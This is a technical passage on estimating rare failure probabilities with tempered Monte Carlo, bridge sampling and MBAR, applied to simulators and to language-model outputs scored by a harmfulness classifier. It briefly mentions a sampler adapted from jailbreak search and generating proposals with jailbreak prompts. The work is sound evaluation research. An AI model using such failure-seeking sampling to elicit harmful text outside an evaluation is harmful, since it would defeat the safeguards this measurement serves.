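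With hard levels, samples that reach the next level have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. If a fraction κ of the samples reaches the next level, the effective sample size is κN, as Catanach and Beck note, and the squared overlap G² is exactly κ. Hard levels are therefore the worst case for the guarantee above. With κ = 0.1, the effective sample size at each stage is 10% of N, whereas with the smooth schedule in the table it never falls below 27%.

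This difference affects the precision of the estimate. With n independent draws per stage, the six hard levels in the toy problem gave a relative variance of about 54/n. The smooth schedule's estimate, which is the product of its mean weights and the final share of failures, has a relative variance of about 7/n. However, the toy problem is unusually favourable to smooth weighting, because an exponential weight can exactly cancel the problem's exponential tail.

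In practice, the samples come from Markov chains, which move more freely under smooth weighting. A chain with a hard level rejects every move that falls below the level, whereas a tempered chain accepts some of these moves and can pass through lower-scoring cases from one group of failures to another. Sinha and colleagues also chose tempering because the exponential weight changes smoothly with the score below the threshold, which gives the sampler a gradient toward failure that a hard level does not provide.

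Hard levels also have practical advantages. They depend only on the order of the scores, so the evaluator does not have to choose a scale. The samples that reach a new level already follow the next distribution, at least approximately, so the chains need no burn-in (the initial period in which a chain moves away from its starting point), as Wagner and colleagues note.

Sinha and colleagues' experiments do not clearly favour either approach. They compared adaptive multilevel splitting with their own tempered method, including a simpler version without the neural networks. The simpler version had a lower error than splitting on four of six problems and a higher error on the other two. On the synthetic problem, the relative mean-square error was 0.016 for splitting and 0.051 for the simpler version. Each figure comes from only ten runs. The simpler version also used gradients, so the results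 do not isolate the effect of the weighting.

The two methods had the same simulation budget. The splitting method dropped a tenth of its samples at each level, which works out at about 119 levels for the synthetic problem, while the tempered method took eleven temperature steps. The tempered method moved all 1,000 samples at each step, compared with about 92 per level for the splitting method, so it could make better use of a large cluster of processors.

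### Bias from using the same samples twice

An adaptive rule uses the same samples to choose β and to estimate the ratio at that β. With a schedule fixed in advance, the product of the mean weights and the final share of failures is an unbiased estimate of p. *Towards Automatic Model Comparison* warns that the estimate may be biased when the schedule is adaptive. Under the mean-weight rule, for example, the mean weight is exactly 0.1 in most steps of every run. If the samples at a step have unusually high scores, the rule chooses a larger β, where the true ratio is below 0.1, but the recorded ratio is still 0.1.

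Suppose we use hard levels in the toy problem, take 1,000 independent draws, and place the first level L at the 100th highest score. We record the probability of reaching L as 0.1, but the true probability is e^(−L), which varies from one set of draws to another. The ratio 0.1/e^(−L) averages 100/99, so at this level the effect makes the estimate about 1% too high on average. Five such levels make it about 5% too high, while the random error with 1,000 draws per level is about 23%.

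With 10,000 draws per level, the bias falls to about 0.5% and the random error to about 7%. *Adaptive Reduced Tempering for Bayesian Inverse Problems and Rare Event Simulation* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2024) reports the same scaling for adaptive tempering, with bias of order 1/N and random error of order 1/√N, where N is the number of draws per level. One large run is therefore safer than many small ones. Averaging a hundred runs with 1,000 draws per level would reduce the random error to 2.3% but leave the 5% bias unchanged.

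The bias disappears in this idealised example if the evaluator places each level at the 101st highest score, so that exactly 100 draws lie above it. For smooth weighting, the evaluator can restore an unbiased estimate by fixing the schedule in a pilot run and then drawing fresh samples.

In *On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, Beskos, Jasra and colleagues (2013) prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimates converge to the true values when an effective-sample-size rule sets each temperature from the current samples. They also prove a central limit theorem, so the errors are approximately normal when there are many samples.

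Many samplers also use the same samples to tune their moves. *Tuning Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers via Greedy Incremental Divergence Minimization* (2025) adapts the step sizes as well as the temperatures. Beskos and colleagues show that, for some methods that adapt only their moves, the tuning adds no variance in the limit of many samples, but they do not prove this for adaptive temperatures.

### Adaptive tempering with a surrogate score

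All of these rules require the score of every sample at every stage. Cérou and colleagues developed adaptive reduced tempering for problems where computing all these scores would take too long. Their method moves the samples using a surrogate S(x), which approximates the true score and is faster to compute, and a rough estimate E(x) of the surrogate's error. It computes the true score only occasionally, to improve the surrogate and to correct the final estimate.

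The method measures the gap between two distributions by relative entropy, the average logarithm of their density ratio under the target distribution. The number of draws that importance sampling needs grows roughly as the exponential of the relative entropy. For hard levels that keep a tenth of the samples, the relative entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. A limit on relative entropy therefore extends the usual splitting rule to smooth distributions. The first step of the toy schedule has a relative entropy of about 0.02, another sign that the step is much shorter than necessary.

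Cérou and colleagues apply two limits of this kind. The first controls the distance between successive values of β, as in ordinary adaptive tempering. The second determines how far the current surrogate can be trusted. It applies to the relative entropy between the distribution tempered with S(x) and one tempered with S(x) − E(x), which gives less weight to cases where the surrogate may be wrong. When the relative entropy exceeds this limit, the sampler has reached a critical temperature and should not raise β further without better information.

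The sampler then draws a case at that temperature, favouring cases with a large estimated error, and computes its true score. It updates the surrogate with that score and resumes from a stored set of samples that is still close enough to the new distribution. Once the surrogate has been accurate enough to reach the final β a chosen number of times, the sampler stops favouring cases with a large estimated error. It then uses the true scores of later draws to compute an importance-sampling estimate of p.

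One test problem modelled heat in a square plate made of blocks with random conductivities, where failure meant reaching a critical temperature. The researchers fitted the first surrogate to five cases from the base distribution. It predicted that the plate could never fail, so relying on it throughout would have given an estimated failure probability of zero. Adaptive reduced tempering added evaluations of the true model closer to the failures, and was about as accurate as standard methods with close to a tenth of the computation.

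This saving depends on an error estimate that takes little computation. When the plate had 25 blocks instead of four, computing and updating the error estimate took so much computation that the method was uncompetitive. Cérou and colleagues also found that an estimate based only on the surrogate could remain substantially biased even when the surrogate converged to the true score.

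## Moving samples from one distribution to the next

Each time β increases, the evaluator has N samples from the old tempered distribution and needs N from the new one. Samplers that carry a population of cases first resample, copying the samples that the new distribution weights more heavily and dropping many of the others. They then apply MCMC moves, which separate the identical copies and explore the new distribution.

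### Resampling

Resampling uses the weights from the adaptive rule, w_i = exp(−(β_(k+1) − β_k)d(x_i)). Sinha and colleagues use multinomial resampling, which draws N samples with replacement, choosing x_i on each draw with probability w_i/Σw_j. The expected number of copies of a sample is its weight divided by the mean weight.

In the fifth step of the toy schedule, β rises from 0.771 to 1.067 and the mean weight is 0.1. A failure has weight 1, so it gets ten copies on average, while a case at x = 5 gets 0.7 and a case at x = 0 gets 0.17. With 1,000 samples, about ten failures become about 100, which matches the rise in the share of failures from 1% to 10%.

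Those 100 failures are only ten distinct cases. Without moves, the next step would turn them into about 330 copies of the same ten, and the estimate would depend on whatever those ten happened to be. Multinomial resampling also discards samples unnecessarily. Even when all the weights are equal, each sample has a 37% chance of getting no copies. Systematic resampling reduces this loss by giving each sample its expected number of copies, rounded up or down.

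The moves after resampling must leave the new tempered distribution unchanged, so that a sample that follows it before a move also follows it afterwards. The copies made by resampling can then spread out and still follow that distribution.

Dorman and colleagues skip resampling. Each chain starts at a new β from its last state at the previous one, and they discard the first 10% of its steps at the new β as burn-in. This avoids duplicates, but a chain that starts far from where the new distribution is concentrated has to get there through its own moves, whereas resampling would probably have replaced it with a copy of a sample closer to that region.

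### Hamiltonian moves for continuous inputs

The simplest way to move a sample made up of simulator parameters is to add random noise to all of them. With dozens of parameters, most random changes make a near-failure less likely or less severe, so the steps have to be small and the chain explores slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients to propose longer moves that the chain will still usually accept.

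HMC treats a case as a ball rolling on a surface whose height is

U(x) = −ln p₀(x) + βd(x),

so that probable cases lie in the valleys. Each move starts the ball with a random velocity v, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and follows it for a short time. The slope of the surface gives the acceleration,

∇ln p₀(x) − β∇d(x).

For a case that does not fail, d(x) = c − g(x), so the second term equals β∇g(x), the gradient of the failure score multiplied by β. For a failure, the second term is zero. At β = 0, the score has no effect and the ball explores the base distribution. As β grows, the score affects the ball's path more.

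Sinha and colleagues divide each move of duration ε into three parts. They add (ε/2)β∇g(x) to the velocity, let the case move under the base distribution alone, and then add the same term again, calculated at the new position. If the base distribution is a standard normal, the middle part has an exact solution:

x′ = x cos ε + v sin ε
v′ = v cos ε − x sin ε.

Exact motion would keep the total energy H = U(x) + |v|²/2 constant. The three-part move changes H slightly, and the chain corrects for this by accepting the move with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)).

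Suppose the score is x itself and a case starts at x = 1 with zero velocity. With ε = π/8 and β = 0, the move takes it to 0.92, back toward ordinary cases. With β = 2, the same move takes it to 1.07, toward failure. The energy falls by about 0.002, so the chain accepts the move.

### Why following the gradient alone gives the wrong probabilities

An evaluator could find failures by pushing every sample up the gradient of the score until it fails. But the resulting samples would not show how probable those failures are, because the pushing squeezes some regions together and stretches others. To correct for this, the evaluator would have to divide the density at each point by the factor by which the push expanded the space around it. That factor depends on the second derivatives of the score, which take a lot of computation for a simulator with many parameters and may not exist.

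The synthetic problem that Sinha and colleagues used shows how badly this can fail. A case consists of two independent standard normal numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its score is the smaller of |x₁| and x₂, and it fails if the score is 3 or more. The failures are therefore in the upper-left and upper-right corners of the plane. Following the gradient raises the smaller of |x₁| and x₂ until the two are equal, after which the sample stays on the line x₂ = |x₁|. This collapses whole regions of the plane onto two diagonal lines. But the second derivatives of the score are zero almost everywhere, so the correction formula would make no adjustment for this squeezing.

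HMC avoids the problem because its moves preserve volume in the combined space of positions and velocities, so the acceptance test uses only the energies before and after the move.

### Flows and surrogate gradients

HMC is inefficient when the probable cases form a thin or sharply curved shape, because a step short enough for the narrow direction makes little progress along the long one. A normalising flow can help. This is an invertible neural network, trained here to map the current samples to something close to a standard normal distribution. Sinha and colleagues make the HMC moves in the flow's coordinates, where the shape is rounder, and map the results back. Training the flow requires no new simulations, and the flow makes neighbouring distributions more alike, which helps in estimating the ratios. The acceptance test uses the true density, so a poorly trained flow should cause extra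 rejections without changing the distribution that the chain samples.

MountainCar, a control task in which a car has to drive up a hill, was the only one of the six test problems on which tempering needed the flow to beat plain sampling. Earlier researchers had proved that their controller would score above 90 from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting velocity, and the controller then failed to score above 90 about 16 times in a million.

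The relative mean-square error was 0.24 for plain sampling, 0.54 for splitting, 0.39 for tempering without a flow, and 0.09 for tempering with the flow. The problem has only two parameters, position and velocity, so an awkwardly shaped failure region can make a sampler perform poorly even in two dimensions. Because the flow also improved the ratio estimates, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better moves.

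Some simulators cannot provide the gradient of the score. For a car-racing game with a rendering engine, Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical interpolation of scores already computed, and used the gradient of this surrogate instead. If the acceptance test uses the real score, an inaccurate gradient only lowers the acceptance rate. Using the surrogate in the acceptance test too can save more simulations, but the chain then samples from the wrong distribution. Adaptive reduced tempering, described above, corrects for this afterwards with some real scores.

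### Truncating and regenerating text

Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so HMC does not apply directly to text. Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, a method that physicists developed for the trajectories of molecules. One move has four steps:

1. Choose a cut position uniformly at random along the completion.
2. Keep the tokens before the cut.
3. Have the model write a new ending in its usual way.
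4. Score the new text, then accept or reject it.

The acceptance probability comes from the general Metropolis–Hastings rule, which allows a change and its reversal to have different probabilities. Write T(x′ | x) for the probability of proposing x′ from x. The chain accepts with probability min(1, r), where

r = [p_β(x′) T(x | x′)] / [p_β(x) T(x′ | x)].

Let k be the kept tokens, y the old ending and y′ the new one. The model's probability for the old text is P(k)P(y | k), and for the new text it is P(k)P(y′ | k). If the old text has L tokens, the chance of choosing this cut and then writing the new ending is P(y′ | k)/L. For the reverse move it is P(y | k)/L′, where L′ is the new length. Substituting gives

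r = [P(k) P(y′ | k) e^(−βd(x′)) × P(y | k)/L′] / [P(k) P(y | k) e^(−βd(x)) × P(y′ | k)/L].

Each of the model's probabilities appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel:

r = exp(−β[d(x′) − d(x)]) × L/L′.

For completions of fixed length, such as the 100-token stories in Dorman and colleagues' experiments, L/L′ is 1 and only the change in shortfall matters. The evaluator therefore does not need the model's weights or token probabilities. A public interface is enough if it lets the user supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue.

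Suppose a classifier scores text by its log-odds of being harmful, with a threshold of 6.9. The current text scores 2.0, so its shortfall is 4.9. The new text scores 1.0, so its shortfall is 5.9, an increase of 1.0. At β = 0.8, the chain accepts the new text with probability exp(−0.8 × 1.0) = 0.45. The chain always accepts a new text that scores higher than the current one. It also always accepts a move between two failures, because both have a shortfall of zero.

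If the old text has 80 tokens and the new one has 120, the length factor is 80/120 and the acceptance probability falls to 0.30. This factor is needed because a longer text has more places to cut, so the particular cut that would reverse the move is less likely. Without it, the chain would oversample longer texts, by a factor proportional to their length. Another option is to choose the cut from a fixed range, up to the maximum length, and leave the text unchanged when the cut falls beyond its end, which removes the length factor.

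### Token substitution and moves in activation space

When x is a prompt and the evaluator has the model's weights, the evaluator can use gradients to guide token substitutions. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, adapted this idea from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks. Their sampler picks a random position in the prompt and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the token there. This single gradient gives a rough estimate of how much substituting each token in the vocabulary would change the score. The sampler then draws a replacement at random, favouring tokens with a large estimated gain.

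The sampler has to visit prompts in proportion to their probability under the target distribution, whereas the jailbreak search only has to find one prompt that works. The sampler's acceptance test therefore has to compare the probability of proposing each substitution with the probability of proposing its reverse, which do not cancel.

Wu and Hilton tested the method on prompts made of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words. In ordinary writing, changing one word also changes the probability of every word after it, so most single substitutions would produce implausible text. The Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, lists independent tokens as one of the experiment's main limitations. If the chain never finds a prompt that triggers the failure, the estimate will probably be zero.

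Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid discrete tokens altogether. They move the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token. These are continuous, so small steps are possible. Their method is a form of splitting with hard score levels. It copies the activations that reach the next level, then moves each one by

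h∇ln π(x) + √(2h) ξ,

where h sets the step size, ξ is random noise and π is a distribution fitted to activations from real inputs. This is a Langevin move. Here, the gradient keeps the activations typical of real inputs and contains no information about the score, which enters only when the sampler rejects moves that fall below the current level.

In tuning tests, simpler moves without this gradient typically had about twice the loss, despite taking twice as many steps. Even with perfect mixing, the fitted distribution may have the wrong tails, and some of the activations may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their largest underestimates to the fitted distribution rather than to poor mixing.

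### How mixing fails

A chain mixes well if its state soon stops depending on where it started. Isolated groups of failures can prevent this. In the synthetic problem, a chain that moves from the corner at (3.2, 3.2) to the one at (−3.2, 3.2) has to cross x₁ = 0, where the shortfall is 3. The tempered density at the midpoint (0, 3.2) is e^(5.12 − 3β) times the density in either corner. At β = 1 the density at the midpoint is about eight times that in the corners, so crossing is easy. At β = 10 the ratio is 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, and a chain that takes small steps will almost never cross.

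A population of samples can still represent both corners if it reached them while β was small. Once β is larger, the moves cannot correct the proportion of samples in each corner, and resampling can eliminate all the samples in a corner that has few. If a corner has three of 1,000 samples and all the weights are equal, multinomial resampling has a 5% chance of dropping all three.

Dorman and colleagues saw chains get stuck in a different way. Under a strong bias toward hard-to-read text, many chains settled on highly repetitive stories. The weight they used rose with the score without limit, so almost any change to an extreme story lowered its weight. Capping the readability score at 15 improved the sampling. The shortfall has a similar cap, because every case beyond the threshold has the same weight.

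They suggest parallel tempering as another remedy, although they did not test it. Several chains run at different values of β and occasionally swap states. A swap between chains i and j has acceptance probability

min(1, exp[(β_i − β_j)(d(x_i) − d(x_j))]).

If a chain at β = 1 has a shortfall of 2 and a chain at β = 0.8 has a shortfall of 5, they swap states with probability e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Through such swaps, a state that is stuck at high β can move to a low β, where it changes easily, while the chain at high β gets a different state.

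The chain also accepts fewer proposals when texts are long, because a regenerated ending is usually typical text, which scores lower than the near-failure text it replaces. Suppose that each token of a near-failure adds 0.1 more to the score than a token of typical text, and that β = 1. Ignoring random variation, replacing the last 10 tokens lowers the score by 1, and the chain accepts 37% of the time. Replacing the last 50 lowers it by 5, and the acceptance rate falls to 0.7%. Averaged over all cut positions, the rate is about 10% for a text of 100 tokens and 1% for a text of 1,000.

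Most accepted moves change only the last few tokens. In the same 100-token example, a move has to replace at least 96 tokens to change the fifth one. A uniformly chosen cut point falls early enough 5% of the time, and the chain accepts fewer than one in 10,000 of these proposals. In 40,000 steps, the number that Dorman and colleagues ran at each bias, we would expect the fifth token to change about 0.1 times, so the chain would explore thousands of endings with effectively the same opening.

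Better proposals could help with long texts. Dorman and colleagues suggest infilling models, which rewrite the middle of a text while keeping both ends. They also suggest writing the new ending with a jailbreak prompt, or with a model fine-tuned to produce failures, so that it is less likely to be ordinary. A smaller model could write the endings more cheaply. If R is the distribution that writes the ending, the acceptance ratio gains the factor

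[P(y′ | k) / R(y′ | k)] × [R(y | k) / P(y | k)].

The evaluator then needs token probabilities from both distributions, and the acceptance rate will be low if they differ too much.

### Chain length, number of chains and move size

The published settings differ widely, partly because the samplers start their chains in different ways.

| | Sinha and colleagues | Dorman and colleagues | Parulekar and Liu |
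|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | Simulator parameters | Completions | Activations |
| Samples or parallel chains | 1,000 | 10 in each direction of bias | 2,000 |
| Moves at each β or level | 8 with a flow, 10 without | 40,000 | 900 |
| Move size | Adjusted to keep acceptance at 40–80% | Uniform cut, replacing about 50 tokens on average | Adjusted toward 57% acceptance |

Sinha and colleagues could use short chains because resampling started each one close to its new distribution. They tried 4, 8, 12 and 16 moves and found little benefit beyond 8, but they tuned this on the synthetic problem and kept the same number for the others. The 900 moves per level in activation space are practical because each one recomputes only the end of the network. If 40% of the samples are kept at each level, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 16 levels and almost 30 million of these small computations.

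With a fixed budget, the evaluator has to choose between more chains and longer ones. More chains reduce the random error but not any bias from stopping too soon, which all the chains share. Longer chains reduce both. Dorman and colleagues compared their estimates with those from the first half of each chain. In parts of the tail, the difference was nearly as large as the estimate, so they treated those values only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The differences were also comparable to the random error or only slightly smaller, and the team concluded that longer chains would help more than additional ones.

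Tiny moves are almost always accepted but barely change the sample, while huge moves are almost always rejected, so the best move size is in between. For Langevin moves in many dimensions, the theoretical best acceptance rate is about 57%. Parulekar and Liu adjust the step size to approach this rate during the first 126 moves at each level and then keep it fixed, because continued adjustment could change the distribution that the chain samples.

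For text, the overall acceptance rate can mislead because late cuts are accepted more often but leave the opening unchanged. Separate acceptance rates for early and late cuts are more informative, along with how often the first few tokens change. If those tokens never change, the evaluator can start more chains from independently written openings, but the sampler must still weight the openings correctly, which separate chains that never mix cannot do by themselves.

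## Estimating the ratios by bridge sampling

After the moves, the evaluator has a set of samples at each β and uses them to estimate each ratio Z_k/Z_(k−1). The mean weight from the adaptive rule is one estimate, but it uses only the samples at β_(k−1). Bridge sampling also uses the samples at β_k, which the sampler has to draw anyway.

### The bridge identity

Write u_k(x) = p₀(x) exp(−β_k d(x)) for the density at β_k before normalising, so that Z_k is its total mass. Choose another unnormalised density u_B, the bridge, with total mass Z_B. Let E_k be an average over the normalised distribution at β_k. Then

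E_(k−1)[u_B/u_(k−1)] = ∫ (u_(k−1)/Z_(k−1)) × (u_B/u_(k−1)) dx = Z_B/Z_(k−1).

The same calculation at β_k gives E_k[u_B/u_k] = Z_B/Z_k. Dividing one result by the other cancels the unknown Z_B:

Z_k/Z_(k−1) = E_(k−1)[u_B/u_(k−1)] / E_k[u_B/u_k].

The evaluator estimates each ratio by replacing each average with the mean over the samples at that β. The formula only requires the bridge's density at existing samples, so the sampler never draws from the bridge. The physicist Charles Bennett used an equivalent identity in 1976 to compute free energies. Meng and Wong introduced it to statisticians in *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity* (1996) and studied which bridges work best.

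If the bridge is u_k itself, the denominator is exactly 1 and the numerator is the mean weight, so the one-sided estimate is a bridge estimate whose bridge is one of the two ends.

Sinha and colleagues use the geometric bridge, u_B = √(u_(k−1)u_k). For tempered distributions this is the density at the midpoint, (β_(k−1) + β_k)/2. With Δ = β_k − β_(k−1), the estimate becomes

r̂_k = mean over samples at β_(k−1) of exp(−Δd/2) ÷ mean over samples at β_k of exp(Δd/2).

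The base density cancels, so the evaluator needs only the shortfalls, which the sampler has already computed.

### One-sided weights and bridges compared

The toy problem shows how much the choice of bridge can matter. Suppose we skip the schedule and jump straight from β = 0 to β = 1.5, where Z is 3 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives the relative variance of four estimates of this ratio, assuming many independent draws. For the two bridges, N is the number of draws at each end.

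| Estimate | Relative variance | Total draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on draws at β = 0 only | 167,000/N | 17 million |
| Weights on draws at β = 1.5 only | 1,200/N | 120,000 |
| Geometric bridge | 390/N | 78,000 |
| Optimal bridge | 89/N | 18,000 |

The first estimate is so poor because 93% of the mean weight comes from cases above 9.2, which the base distribution produces once in 10,000 draws. The bridge distribution's mass lies between the two distributions, so each set of samples only has to overlap with the bridge.

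Meng and Wong found a similar pattern for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. With 100 draws in total and centres three standard deviations apart, the typical error was 900% of the true ratio for one-sided weights, 58% for the geometric bridge and 40% for the optimal bridge. When the centres were five standard deviations apart, even the optimal bridge had an error of 144%. A bridge allows longer steps, but the evaluator still needs intermediate distributions when the two ends are far apart.

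Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, also cite experiments from applied work in which bridges reduced the relative mean-square error by factors of 5 to 30, compared with using the same amount of data from one distribution.

### The optimal bridge

Let s_(k−1) and s_k be the fractions of the combined samples that come from each distribution, and let p_(k−1) and p_k be the normalised densities. For independent draws, the bridge with the smallest error is

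u_B ∝ p_(k−1)p_k / (s_(k−1)p_(k−1) + s_k p_k).

Where one density is much smaller than the other, the bridge is roughly proportional to the smaller one, so it concentrates on cases that both distributions produce. Bennett stated this result without proof, and Meng and Wong proved it.

The formula contains the normalised densities, so using it requires the ratio that the evaluator is trying to estimate. The solution is to start from a guess, such as the geometric estimate, and update it repeatedly. Write w = exp(−Δd) for a sample's weight and r for the current guess. With equal numbers of samples, the update is

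new r = mean over samples at β_(k−1) of w/(r + w) ÷ mean over samples at β_k of 1/(r + w).

With unequal numbers of samples, s_(k−1)r + s_k w replaces r + w in both places. Meng and Wong proved that each update moves the guess closer to a single limit, whatever the starting value. The weights stay the same, so the iteration requires no further model runs.

Suppose four samples at β_(k−1) have weights of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and four samples at β_k have weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. The mean weight of the first group gives a ratio of 0.168, and the geometric bridge gives 0.195. One update from 0.195 gives 0.187, and further updates do not change the third decimal place.

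If we pick a sample at random from the combined set and see only its weight w, the probability that it came from β_k is w/(r + w). At the limit, the samples from β_(k−1) have the same average probability of coming from β_k as the samples from β_k have of coming from β_(k−1). In this example, both averages are 0.346.

The optimal bridge loses some of its advantage when the samples come from Markov chains. Its formula depends on how much information each set of samples contains, and the sample counts give the wrong balance if the two chains mix at different speeds. In the example with two normal distributions, Meng and Wong found that a large enough error in this balance made the optimal bridge worse than the geometric one, unless the distributions were far apart. They suggest considering a less sensitive bridge when the balance could be wrong by more than a factor of about five. The geometric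 bridge doesn't use the sample counts, so it is a reasonable default for neighbouring distributions that overlap well.

### Estimating all the constants together

Each pairwise bridge uses samples from only two adjacent values of β. The estimate of Z₅/Z₄, for example, uses only the samples at β₄ and β₅, even though the samples at β₃ also overlap with those at β₅. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) estimates all the normalising constants together from all the samples. Shirts and Chodera developed it for molecular simulations in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* (2008).

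Suppose there are N_k samples at each β_k, and number all the samples together as x₁, x₂ and so on, with shortfalls d₁, d₂ and so on. The estimates satisfy

Ẑ_i = Σ_n exp(−β_i d_n) / [Σ_k (N_k/Ẑ_k) exp(−β_k d_n)],

with one equation for each β_i. The outer sum runs over every sample, whichever distribution it came from. Each constant appears on both sides, so the evaluator starts with a guess, computes the right-hand sides and repeats until the values stop changing. The equations determine the constants only up to a common factor, which setting Ẑ₀ = 1 fixes.

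This is importance sampling from a mixture. Apart from a factor of p₀, the denominator is the density of the combined samples multiplied by their total number. A sample therefore counts for less if the schedule produces it often. With only two distributions, the equations reduce to Bennett's method.

The failure probability follows without another ratio. Shirts and Chodera show that the same solution gives the constant of any further distribution, even one with no samples. The distribution needed here is the base distribution restricted to failures, and its total mass is p. Every failure has a shortfall of zero, so every exponential in its denominator is 1, and the estimate becomes

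p̂ = (number of failures among all the samples) / Σ_k (N_k/Ẑ_k).

With 1,000 samples at each of the seven β values in the toy schedule, we expect about 444 failures. Most come from the last β, about 100 from the one before, and about 10 from the one before that. The denominator is about 444 million, which gives p̂ = 10⁻⁶.

If a separate test defines failure, as in the section on scores, the evaluator instead adds up 1/[Σ_k (N_k/Ẑ_k) exp(−β_k d_n)] over the samples that fail the test.

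Dorman and colleagues use MBAR for text, but their paper contains a discrepancy that matters to anyone implementing it. They define the mixture with a weight α_k for each distribution and give the optimal weight as 1/N_k, citing Shirts and Chodera. In Shirts and Chodera's equations, N_k multiplies each density, so the weights should be proportional to the sample counts:

α_k = N_k / Σ_j N_j.

With 9,000 samples at one β and 1,000 at another, the correct weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Weights proportional to 1/N_k would be 0.1 and 0.9, so the estimate would depend mostly on the smaller set. It would still converge to the true value, as it does with any fixed positive weights that add up to 1, but it would be less precise. When every β has the same number of samples, both rules give equal weights.

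For large numbers of independent samples, MBAR has the lowest variance in a broad class of bridge estimates that includes the pairwise ones. Shirts and Chodera tested it on measurements of a DNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, stretched under 16 different forces. For lengths that the hairpin rarely reached under one force, combining all 16 recordings gave error bars more than ten times smaller than using the recording at that force alone. Combining the recordings also uses 16 times as much data, but that much data at the same force would normally make the error bars only four times smaller.

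Shirts and Chodera's error formula assumes uncorrelated samples, so they thinned each recording first. *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis* (2022) examines the method's errors in the limit of many samples. Error bars for real chains need further checks, which the next section covers.

### Warping

Better overlap between the distributions reduces the error of any bridge estimate. Adding more β values improves overlap, but each added value requires another round of sampling. Warping instead improves overlap by changing the coordinates in which the evaluator compares the distributions.

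Let y = W(x) be an invertible map with inverse x = V(y). In the new coordinates, the unnormalised density is

φ(y) = u(V(y)) |det J_V(y)|,

where J_V is the matrix of derivatives of V, and its determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near y. By the usual rule for changing variables, the integral of φ over y equals the integral of u over x. The map therefore leaves Z unchanged, and the evaluator can use a different map for each distribution without affecting the ratio.

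Suppose u₁(x) = exp(−x²/2) and u₂(x) = 5 exp(−(x − 3)²/2), so that Z₂/Z₁ = 5. The overlap coefficient G is only 0.32. If we subtract 3 from every sample of the second distribution, φ₂ is exactly 5φ₁ in the new coordinates, and G is 1. Every sample then gives the ratio 5 with no random error.

Real distributions need more flexible maps, so Sinha and colleagues use the normalising flows described earlier, one for each β, to bring each distribution close to a standard normal. The estimate has the same form as before:

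r̂_k = mean over samples at β_(k−1) of √(φ_k/φ_(k−1)) ÷ mean over samples at β_k of √(φ_(k−1)/φ_k).

Warping requires additional simulation. To compute φ_k for a sample from β_(k−1), the evaluator maps the sample into the common coordinates and then back through the other distribution's map. The result is usually a new case, which must be simulated to get its score. This adds two simulations per sample at each step, as much computation as two more Hamiltonian moves. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the version without flows made two more moves per step, so the total computation matched.

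The version with flows had a lower error on all six test problems, by factors ranging from 1.3 on one of the rocket designs to 10 on the synthetic problem. As on MountainCar, some of this gain may come from better moves.

A poorly trained flow can leave the overlap low, or even reduce it, and the estimate then needs more samples. The theory for the warped estimate assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which Sinha and colleagues acknowledge is hard to guarantee for a deep network. Text has no continuous coordinates to shift or stretch, so the method does not carry over to it directly.

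### The final estimate and its error

The estimate of the failure probability is the product of the estimated ratios and the fraction a_K of failures among the samples at the last β:

p̂ = r̂₁ × r̂₂ × … × r̂_K × a_K.

In practice, the evaluator adds logarithms, because a product of many small numbers can fall below the smallest value that a computer can store.

Sinha and colleagues derive the error of this estimate for the geometric bridge in their Proposition 1. Write G(i, j) for the overlap coefficient between the distributions at β_i and β_j, and s for the share of failures at the last β. With N samples at each β, the relative mean-square error is approximately

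(2/N) Σ_(k=1…K) [1/G(k−1, k)² − 1]
− (2/N) Σ_(k=1…K−1) [G(k−1, k+1) / (G(k−1, k) G(k, k+1)) − 1]
+ (1 − s)/(sN).

The first line is the random error of the separate ratios. In the numerator of r̂_k, the term exp(−Δd/2) has mean Z_B/Z_(k−1), and its square has mean Z_k/Z_(k−1). Its relative variance is therefore

(Z_k/Z_(k−1)) / (Z_B/Z_(k−1))² − 1 = Z_(k−1)Z_k/Z_B² − 1 = 1/G² − 1,

because G = Z_B/√(Z_(k−1)Z_k) for the geometric bridge. The denominator has the same relative variance, which accounts for the factor of 2.

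The second line is needed because the samples at β_k enter both r̂_k and r̂_(k+1). If these samples happen to have unusually large shortfalls, the denominator of r̂_k rises and the numerator of r̂_(k+1) falls, so both ratios come out too low. In the toy problem, these errors reinforce each other at every step, so the bracket is negative and subtracting it increases the total.

The last line is the relative variance of counting failures at the final β.

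The result holds for large N and assumes that the chains run long enough for their final states to be independent draws from the right distributions. The samples from a single run are enough to estimate every quantity in it. However, samples that miss an entire group of failures can still show a high overlap, so the estimate can be far off even when the calculated error is small.

### The error in the toy problem

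For tempered distributions, the overlap coefficient comes directly from the normalising constants:

G(a, b) = Z((a + b)/2) / √(Z(a)Z(b)),

where a and b are now values of β. The exact formula for Z gives every term for the six-step schedule.

| Source of error | Contribution, multiplied by N |
|---|---|
| The six ratios | 2.17 |
| Neighbouring ratios that share samples | 1.28 |
| Counting failures at the last β | 2.00 |
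| **Total from Proposition 1** | **5.46** |
| Last ratio and failure count that share samples | 0.65 |
| **Corrected total** | **6.11** |

The additional row accounts for a term missing from the proof. The proof treats the failure count as independent of the ratios, but Sinha and colleagues' algorithm computes the count from the same samples as the denominator of the last ratio. An unusually large number of failures in those samples lowers the denominator and so raises the ratio. The missing term is 2(1 − 1/m)/N, where m, the mean of exp(Δd/2) at the last β, is about 1.49 here. An evaluator could avoid it by counting failures in a fresh set of samples.

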